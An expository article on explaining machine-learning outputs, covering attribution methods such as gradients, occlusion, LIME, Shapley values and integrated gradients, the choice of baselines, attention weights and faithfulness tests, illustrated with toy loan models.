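# Explaining the outputs of machine-learning models by their inputs, training data and parameters

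## What it is to explain a model's output

Explaining a machine-learning model's output means saying why the model produced it. Researchers call this field explainable AI or interpretability, and the models they study range from credit-scoring formulas with a few inputs to language models that write essays.

Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. One explanation is that the applicant paid three bills late, and the model would have approved the loan if only one had been late. Another is that the bank's engineers built the model from earlier loans, and many borrowers with similar records defaulted on them. A model built without those cases would have approved the loan. A third is that one unit inside the model becomes highly active on applications like this one. When an engineer switches that unit off, the model approves the loan.

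All of these can be true at once, because they explain the same refusal by different means. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Räz (2024) sorts explanations by what someone wants explained and what does the explaining. He uses this scheme to dispute the common claim that people affected by a decision have no interest in a model's inner workings. They may not want the workings explained to them, but the workings may still explain the refusal.

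### The working vocabulary

A model is a function: it takes an input, written x, and returns an output, f(x). Its parameters are the numbers inside it that fix which function it is. A toy lending model might have three of them:

logit = 0.5 + 0.04 × (income in thousands) − 0.9 × (late payments)

An applicant who earns 40,000 and has paid late three times gets a raw score of 0.5 + 1.6 − 2.7 = −0.6. This score is a logit, the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of repayment, here about 0.35. With one late payment, the logit would be 1.2 and the probability about 0.77. The logit is convenient to explain because the inputs' contributions to it add up. Each late payment lowers the logit by 0.9 whatever the income, but its effect on the probability depends on what the probability was before. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey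 of methods for scoring inputs, uses f for the logit of one class whenever a model chooses among several.

A training procedure sets these parameters by adjusting them on examples with known outcomes, here old loans that borrowers did or did not repay. A loss measures how bad the predictions are. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For the applicant above, this loss is about 1.04 if the loan would have been repaid and 0.44 if not. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the procedure repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers then check the model on examples that they kept out of training. Explanation methods also use gradients, but they often use the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, with the parameters held fixed.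 In the toy model, the gradient of the logit with respect to late payments is −0.9.

A neural network stacks many small functions of this kind. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once the model is in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this distinction in its glossary and puts the largest networks at trillions of parameters.

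A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a US government commission's guide for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sentence is a series of outputs, so anyone explaining it has to choose which token or group of tokens to explain.

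### Scores for inputs, training examples and components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts the different explanations of the loan into one notation. The input x consists of features xᵢ, which may be pixels, tokens or fields on a form. The model learned from training examples x⁽ʲ⁾ and has components cₖ, which may be neurons, layers or subnetworks, as the investigator chooses. An attribution takes one output f(x) and gives a score to every feature, every training example or every component.

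| What receives a score | Symbol | In the loan case | How to perturb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input feature xᵢ | φᵢ(x) | The number of late payments | Change the number and run the model again |
| Training example x⁽ʲ⁾ | ψⱼ(x) | One earlier loan | Leave the loan out and train the model again |
| Component cₖ | γₖ(x) | One neuron | Switch the neuron off and run the model again |

Zhang and colleagues find three techniques in all of these literatures. The first is perturbation, which means changing something and watching the output. The second is to take gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change without anyone having to make it. The third is linear approximation, in which the investigator makes many different changes, records the outputs, and fits a weighted sum that predicts them. The weights then serve as the scores. Zhang and colleagues grant that some methods fit none of these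 categories. The computation required also varies enormously. Switching off a neuron takes one more run of the model, while leaving a loan out of the training data means training the model again.

When one kind of score reveals no problem, another kind still might. Zhang and colleagues describe a model whose input scores show no reliance on sensitive features, although component scores uncover a set of neurons that encode biased patterns. Input scores and training-data scores also provide different information. A map of important pixels may highlight a zebra's stripes without showing where the model learned about stripes, while a score for a training photograph does not show which part of the photograph mattered. For this reason, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents a method that links a prediction to particular regions of training images. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*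 (2026) traces internal units back to training data and checks the link by intervening on the data instead of relying on correlations.

Attribution is only one kind of explanation. Sarpong and Commey also count rules, similar cases and statements of what would have changed the decision, and they warn against reading attributions as causal claims. A large score for late payments describes the bank's model and doesn't show whether paying late makes borrowers default.

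### One decision or the whole model

A loan applicant asks about one decision, while a bank executive may want to know whether the model rests on sensible grounds across all applicants. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes the whole model's behaviour. In their bank example, a loan officer checking an approval looks at similar applicants whom the bank also approved, a refused applicant wants to know a few factors he could change, and an executive gets a simpler model that imitates the original.

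Sources differ on whether enough local explanations add up to a global one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats "Why did my loan get rejected?" as the standard local question and says that answers to it do not lead to an understanding of the system. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that local evidence can gradually reveal global tendencies. The answer depends largely on the model. In the toy formula, the local explanation is also the global one, since a late payment lowers every applicant's score by 0.9. In a neural network, the effect of a late payment can vary from one applicant to the next. Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map of the pixels that matter.

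Local questions are also not always easier to compute than global ones. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine a model's output. They found that, for neural networks and decision trees, finding the smallest set for one particular input is computationally harder than finding the smallest set that works for all inputs.

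The toy formula also differs from a large network in that anyone can read it. To explain the network, people resort to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a finished model that was not trained to provide them. The distinction between readable and unreadable models is not sharp, however. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean any of several things: that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that every part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. A linear formula with thousands of inputs fails the first test, and one with heavily processed inputs fails the second. Even a coefficient with an obvious meaning can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age. Some researchers design models to be readable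 from the start, an approach with its own successes and drawbacks.

### Why this rather than that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One finding, which he thought most AI researchers had missed, is that when people ask why P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than Q. P is called the fact and Q, which often goes unspoken, is called the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, one answer is that she was hot. This explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either.

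Miller's example of a program that classifies pictures of arthropods shows that the explanation of an output can depend on which alternative it is compared with. In his simplified table, beetles have six legs and two eyes, spiders have eight legs and eight eyes, and flies have six legs and five eyes. The number of legs can explain why the program labeled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider". It cannot explain why the program labeled the same picture "beetle" rather than "fly", because beetles and flies both have six legs, so that explanation has to cite the number of eyes.

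Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so answering "why beetle rather than fly?" means explaining the difference f_beetle(x) − f_fly(x). If having six legs raises both logits by the same amount, it contributes a good deal to the beetle logit but nothing to the difference. An attribution for the beetle logit alone would rank the legs near the top, even though they don't explain why beetle is more probable than fly.

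Miller takes several forms of contrast from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. The loan applicant could ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, why it refused this loan but approved a neighbour's, or why it refused now but approved in January. If the applicant's file is the same as in January but the bank has since retrained its model, no score over input features can account for the change, because the difference lies in the training data and the parameters. Räz notes more generally that contrasts can concern models and data as well as inputs.

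He also denies that every explanation needs a foil. One can simply ask why an applicant received a certain prediction, and if the predictor is a linear formula with few variables, a complete answer exists. That seems right, but the objection is weaker for a large network. Nobody could take in the complete answer there, and a foil helps by reducing the number of causes that matter.

A contrastive explanation is easily confused with a counterfactual one, which gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) treats the two as distinct when a model chooses among several classes, but says the distinction blurs for yes-or-no decisions. Loan decisions are usually yes-or-no, which may be why discussions of credit so often treat the two as the same.

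Miller also concludes that a list of causes, even a correct one, is not yet an explanation, because people pick one or two causes out of many and expect others to do the same for them. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explaining as reasoning from insights into a model in light of what the listener already knows. On either account, the scores from any attribution method still have to be turned into an explanation, and two people may need different explanations from the same scores.

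### What people want from an interpretable model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a model that predicts well often needs no explanation. Sorting letters by postal code, for example, is a well-studied problem, and people trust the machines that do it without an explanation. People need explanations when the problem that engineers gave the model leaves out something people care about. Lipton had reached much the same view a year earlier, arguing that people demand interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't match the real consequences of using it.

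People want different things from an explanation. Lipton found that papers used "interpretable" for at least five aims: trust in the model, clues about causes in the world, confidence that the model will still work under new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. A model can serve one of these aims and fail another. Lipton cites a model that predicted death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern.

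Two aims conflict in credit scoring. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose a simple statistical model partly because it is interpretable. The model's inputs include late payments and the ratio of debt to available credit. A borrower who learns this can ask for a higher credit limit, spend the same amount, and improve the ratio without becoming more likely to repay. The explanation therefore helps the borrower but makes the score a worse predictor of repayment.

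Ten years later, the meaning of "interpretability" is no more settled. Sarpong and Commey define it as a property of a model, namely how far someone who knows only the model's structure can predict what it will do, check it and change it. *Math for AI safety* treats it as the activity of reverse-engineering a trained network into structure that people can understand, and intervening on the network to confirm the result. A bank could satisfy the first definition by using a short formula, without doing any reverse-engineering. Lipton's request that every claim of interpretability come with a definition is therefore still relevant.

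He also warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to please an audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that sound right but mislead. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and may decide whether the defendant goes free based on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

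## Scoring the parts of the input

Researchers have many ways to score input features, and the scores can disagree even for a model with only two features. Take two small models whose features x₁ and x₂ are each 1 for yes or 0 for no:

Model A: f(x) = x₁x₂

Model B: f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Model A outputs 1 only if both features are 1, while model B outputs 1 if at least one is. A bank might use A to approve people who have both a steady job and a guarantor, and B to approve people who have either. Suppose an applicant has both, so x = (1, 1) and both models approve. The baseline, the value that stands in for a feature's absence, is 0 for each feature, and both models output 0 at (0, 0).

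### Gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explained image classifiers with the gradient of the output with respect to the input. If a class's score were a weighted sum of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. Near a particular image I₀, a deep network's score is approximately such a sum, with w equal to the derivative of S at I₀. The paper's saliency maps show the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels at each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map, however many pixels there are.

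For model A, the derivatives are x₂ and x₁, so the scores at (1, 1) are (1, 1). For model B, the derivatives are 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, so the scores are (0, 0). This is odd, because B would have refused the applicant if both features had been absent. The gradient only describes tiny changes, and a tiny change in one feature doesn't affect B while the other feature is 1.

Real networks have flat regions of this kind too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x accounts for the entire output.

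Several variants try to improve on the plain gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. The gradients of single pixels tend to be noisy, so Grad-CAM works with grids of activations inside the network, usually in the last convolutional layer, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a coarse heat map that one can enlarge to the size of the image.

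### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline and records the drop in the output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ at its baseline)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and tracked the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the model must be run again for every position of the square.

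For model A, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1). For model B, removing either one changes nothing, so the scores are (0, 0). Both pairs match the gradients, because each formula is linear in either feature when the other is held fixed. A's scores add up to 2 although the output only rose by 1, and B's add up to 0. Occlusion always removes one feature from an otherwise complete input, so it cannot detect when either of two features can make up for the loss of the other.

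### LIME

LIME removes several features at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. Write 1 for a part that is present and 0 for a part that is absent.
2. Switch off random sets of parts, and run the model on each altered input z.
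3. Weight each result by its closeness to the original input, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ controls how quickly the weights fall.
4. Pick at most K parts and fit a weighted sum g that makes the total of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² as small as possible. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Two features give only four combinations, so one can use them all instead of sampling. If D is ordinary straight-line distance and σ = 1, the original input has weight 1, each input with one feature missing has weight 0.37, and (0, 0) has weight 0.14. The best fit gives (0.73, 0.73) for model A and (0.27, 0.27) for model B. These scores approach those from occlusion as σ shrinks and (1/2, 1/2) for both models as σ grows, but nothing about the bank's model determines which σ is right.

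Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on examples kept out of training. The explanations showed, as the accuracy figure alone could not, that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

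They also described two limits of the method. No set of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is a property of the whole picture. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. The method also takes time because it has to run the model many times. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

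### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. To score a model's features, the method starts with every feature absent and adds them one at a time. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders.

In model A, the output stays at 0 if x₁ arrives first and rises from 0 to 1 if x₁ arrives second, so the average credit for x₁ is 1/2. In model B, x₁ gets a credit of 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, which also averages 1/2. By symmetry, x₂ has the same average credit, so the scores are (1/2, 1/2) for both models.

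For d features, write v(S) for the output when only the features in a set S are present. The score of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They considered all explanations that add up one score per feature and asked for three properties, or axioms:

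- Local accuracy: the scores, plus the output when everything is absent, add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy all three properties. LIME's fit for model A does not satisfy them all, because its weighted sum predicts about 0.93 at (1, 1), where the model outputs 1. Lundberg and Lee also found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values with different weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the complete and empty inputs, so the fit has to be exact at both.

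Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula covers every set of features, and thirty features have 2³⁰ sets, more than a billion. For some models, algorithms can avoid going through every set. Lundberg and Lee note that for a weighted sum with independent features, the score is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. But Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues showed in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) that the calculation can be intractable even for logistic regression, the type of model in the toy lending example, when the output to explain is the probability instead of the logit.

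*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier work on which models allow exact Shapley values to be computed in a reasonable amount of time. With a fixed baseline, this is possible for decision trees and for groups of trees whose outputs are added together, but it is hard if the trees vote on a class instead. For neural networks, it is hard even with a fixed baseline, the simplest case. Shapley values reported for a large network are almost certainly approximations.

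### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues found a cheaper way around the flat regions that defeat the plain gradient. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the line consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. On this line, the derivative with respect to x₁ is α for model A and 1 − α for model B. Both average 1/2, so both models get the scores (1/2, 1/2). In practice, a computer adds up gradients at 20 to 300 points, although Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

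They justified the method by axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. The main axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output from the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
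- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their parts are arranged.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

The original paper claimed that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that preserves symmetry, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the result by adding further axioms. One requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from pounds to thousands of pounds.

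Shapley values with a fixed baseline also satisfy the listed axioms, but they can differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues use the model min(x₁, x₂) with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 unless both features change from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

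Integrated gradients also depends on what the model does between the allowed inputs. For yes-or-no features, max(x₁, x₂) gives the same outputs as model B. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that max has no derivative anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its integrated gradients don't exist there.

Every method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give (1/2, 1/2) to both model A and model B, because completeness makes the scores add up to 1 and symmetry makes them equal. Such a method therefore can't show whether the bank required both features or would have accepted either. Occlusion does show the difference, but its scores don't add up to 1. One remedy is to score pairs of features as well. The quantity f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Zhang and colleagues describe extensions of both Shapley values and integrated gradients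 that score interactions, but these produce many more numbers to read.

### What counts as absent

A model usually can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose a replacement value. That choice can change whether a feature counts for or against a result. In the toy lending formula, the applicant earned 40,000 and had paid late three times. Against a baseline of zero income and zero late payments, income contributes +1.6 to the logit and the late payments −2.7. If the average applicant earns 50,000 and has paid late once, then against that baseline income contributes −0.4 and the late payments −1.8. Income counts in the applicant's favour in the first explanation and against them in the second, and both are correct because they use different baselines.

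An average baseline can also distinguish model A from model B. If each feature is 1 for half of applicants, independently of the other, model A approves a quarter of them and model B three quarters. Shapley values then divide the difference between a model's output and its average output among the features, giving (3/8, 3/8) for A and (1/8, 1/8) for B. The values for A are larger because it approves fewer applicants, so an approval is further from its average.

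When features depend on each other, there is more than one way to average over the missing ones. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and doesn't use x₂, but the two features always match in the data, and half of applicants have both. The marginal approach fills in a missing feature without regard to the features that are present. For an applicant with both, it gives scores of (1/2, 0), but it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0) that never occur. The conditional approach fills in only values that fit the features present. Because x₂ determines x₁ in this data, the scores are (1/4, 1/4), so x₂ gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

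Marginal scores seem better for finding out what the model computes. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also found that conditional scores are very sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while noting that one usually has to estimate the distribution it needs. Lundberg and Lee also defined SHAP using conditional averages, but according to Marzouk and colleagues, popular SHAP software typically computes the marginal version. A chart labelled "SHAP values" doesn't by itself show which version it uses.

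For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended an all-zero, black picture as the baseline. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if it belongs to the object. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews medical-imaging work in which zero baselines gave unreliable results and averages did better. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, average, padding and mask baselines on text and found that zero did well, though the differences were small. There is probably no best baseline for all purposes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends choosing one according to what the explanation is meant to reveal. For example, with an average weather state as the baseline, the scores explain why a forecast differs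 from the forecast for average conditions.

A mask token, which is a placeholder for a hidden word, is a natural baseline for models trained to fill in masked words, because it appears often in their training inputs. Ordinary language models are trained only to predict the next token, so a mask or an all-zero vector is an unfamiliar input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoided this problem by training Steerling-8B, a language model that reconstructs masked text. Its token scores use a baseline that the model learned to treat as "no information at this position".

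Researchers must also choose a baseline when they test attribution methods by deleting features. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, even for linear models, this choice can determine which method scores best.

### The methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that all five methods do the same kind of thing. Each finds the simple model g that best imitates f around the input x:

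g* = argmin over g of the average loss ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)

Here ξ is a random change to the input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning which changes they make, and in their loss, which measures how badly g imitates f. Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching compares their slopes.

| Method | Changes to the input | Loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
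| Gradients | Add vanishingly small noise | Gradient matching | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | Switch off one feature at a time | Squared error | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| LIME, σ = 1 | Switch off sets of features, favouring small changes | Squared error | (0.73, 0.73) | (0.27, 0.27) |
| Kernel SHAP | Switch off sets of features, with Shapley's weights | Squared error | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

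On this view, two methods can disagree about a prediction because they describe the model's behaviour over different sets of inputs. Han and colleagues also proved that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood will be inaccurate in some other, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. It therefore makes little sense to ask which method is best without naming a neighbourhood. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, don't fit the framework.

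Han and colleagues argued that if the model is a weighted sum, a good explanation should recover its coefficients. In experiments on national life expectancy and on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, gradients and SmoothGrad recovered them, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients returned each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous features, and methods that switch features off for yes-or-no features.

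The argument for continuous features is not entirely convincing. In the toy lending model, the gradient for late payments is −0.9 for everyone, while the gradient times the input is −2.7 for someone who has paid late three times. An engineer checking the formula wants the gradient, but an applicant asking what hurt their score is probably looking for the product. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners regularly inspect these products when debugging linear models.

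### From one output to a whole text

When a model writes text, one can score the input separately for each output token, as Sundararajan and colleagues did with a translation network. For a German translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", most of the credit for "Morgen" went to "morning", and most of the credit for "und" to "and".

A table of scores for every pair of tokens is unreadable for a long answer, so researchers often score larger units. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as giving each retrieved document, example or earlier message one score for its contribution to a response. The log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, is a convenient output to explain. The investigator keeps the response fixed, removes a document, and measures how much less probable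 the response becomes.

This method, called occlusion, has the weakness seen with model B. If two documents both contain the answer, removing either one may barely change the probability, so both get scores near zero. The same can happen if the model learned the answer in training and could produce it without the documents.

Long answers complicate scoring further, because each token can depend on tokens the model has just written. Suppose a prompt says that Ana has 3 pens, buys 4 more and then doubles her total, and the model writes "7" and then "14". The "14" may depend directly on the "7" and on the word "doubles", but hardly at all on the "3" and the "4". A method that scores only the prompt's direct effects would then make the "3" and the "4" look irrelevant.

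*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) corrects this by passing credit back through the generated text. If 80% of the score for "14" comes from "7", and the score for "7" comes half from "3" and half from "4", then "3" and "4" each get 40% of the credit for "14".

### Attention weights

Some people treat a language model's attention weights as if they were attributions. Most language models are transformers, in which units called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights aⱼ to the tokens it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs Σ aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed at token j. The model already computes these weights when it runs, and they appear to rank the tokens by importance.

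Attention weights are disputed as explanations because a large weight need not mean a large contribution. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. If two tokens have identical vectors, shifting weight between them does not change the output. After the first layer, the vector at a token's position also contains information from other tokens, so the weight on that position does not measure the contribution of that token alone.

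Sundararajan and colleagues objected more broadly to using attention as a proxy for attribution. In the older recurrent networks they discussed, an input word could also influence the output through the network's memory, so attention captured only part of its influence. Transformers have other routes too, since each layer adds its result to the token's existing vector. Attention weights are still useful evidence about one step of the computation. A weight of zero, for example, shows that a head took nothing directly from that position. But a score for an input word has to account for the remaining steps as well.

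### Methods for large language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods for large language models mostly combine older techniques. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), which studies language models that write optimisation algorithms, names AttnLRP, Progressive Inference and JoPA as the leading methods, and uses AttnLRP to find which parts of a long prompt matter. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the units of the layer before, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input, keeping the total constant. It is fast, but Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the original version can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

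*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha, 2026) argues that most existing methods suit models that process a whole text at once but fit poorly with models that write one token at a time. HETA combines three measurements: how influence passes between tokens across the layers, the slope and curvature of the output as a token changes, and how much the predicted probabilities shift when the token is masked. The paper reports that HETA beats earlier methods on faithfulness and on agreement with human annotators. Agreement with annotators shows only that the scores are plausible.

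Attribution methods can also have biases of their own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two text classifiers. In one experiment, which used meaningless strings of full stops and commas, plain gradients and integrated gradients tended to rank different punctuation marks and positions first. The biases varied with the method, the type of model and the random seed, so a high score for the first word of a sentence may partly reflect the method that produced it.

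## What makes an explanation faithful and how this is tested

When two attribution methods disagree about an output, both may seem reasonable, so the scores alone rarely show which one to believe. The standard that matters is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model produced its output. Several other properties are easier to measure, and researchers have often measured those instead.

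### Plausibility, accuracy and fidelity

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of a model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although every explanation would be false.

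Faithfulness also differs from the model's accuracy. A faithful explanation of a model's mistake describes how the model made it. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct answers supplied by people, which show what the model should have done. The two properties can change separately. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained classifiers on human-rights judgments with and without a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. The penalty did not change how well the classifiers performed, but SHAP explanations did worse on one common faithfulness test in all five training runs.

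Fidelity is the degree to which a simple stand-in reproduces a model's decisions. A stand-in can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong about how the model reaches those decisions. Suppose a bank's model is a lookup table that stores a formula's decision for every possible application. The formula, used as a stand-in, predicts every decision in the table, but the table never adds or multiplies. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and the lookup table is a counterexample.

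Input scores partly avoid this problem because they only describe how the output depends on the input, so researchers can test them by changing the input.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues, the Guide Labs team that trained Steerling-8B, turn this idea into a definition. They call an attribution faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

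- Agreement: the scores predict what each intervention does to the output. If the actual change is Δ and the scores imply a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.
- Validity: the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

Agreement depends on which interventions one includes. For example, for Model A from the previous section, f(x) = x₁x₂, occlusion gives the scores (1, 1) at x = (1, 1), while the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

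| Features removed | Actual drop in the output | Drop implied by occlusion | Drop implied by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Occlusion scores match the effect of removing either feature alone but not the effect of removing both, which is the only effect that Shapley values match. No pair of scores fits all three rows. The closest pair, (2/3, 2/3), is off by 1/3 in each row, so an attribution for this model can be faithful to all three interventions only if ξ is at least 1/3.

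A measure called infidelity averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average over interventions of (Δ − Δ̂)²

If the test only removes single features, the infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 1/4 for Shapley values. If it weights the three rows equally, the infidelity is 1/3 for occlusion and 1/6 for Shapley values, so the ranking reverses.

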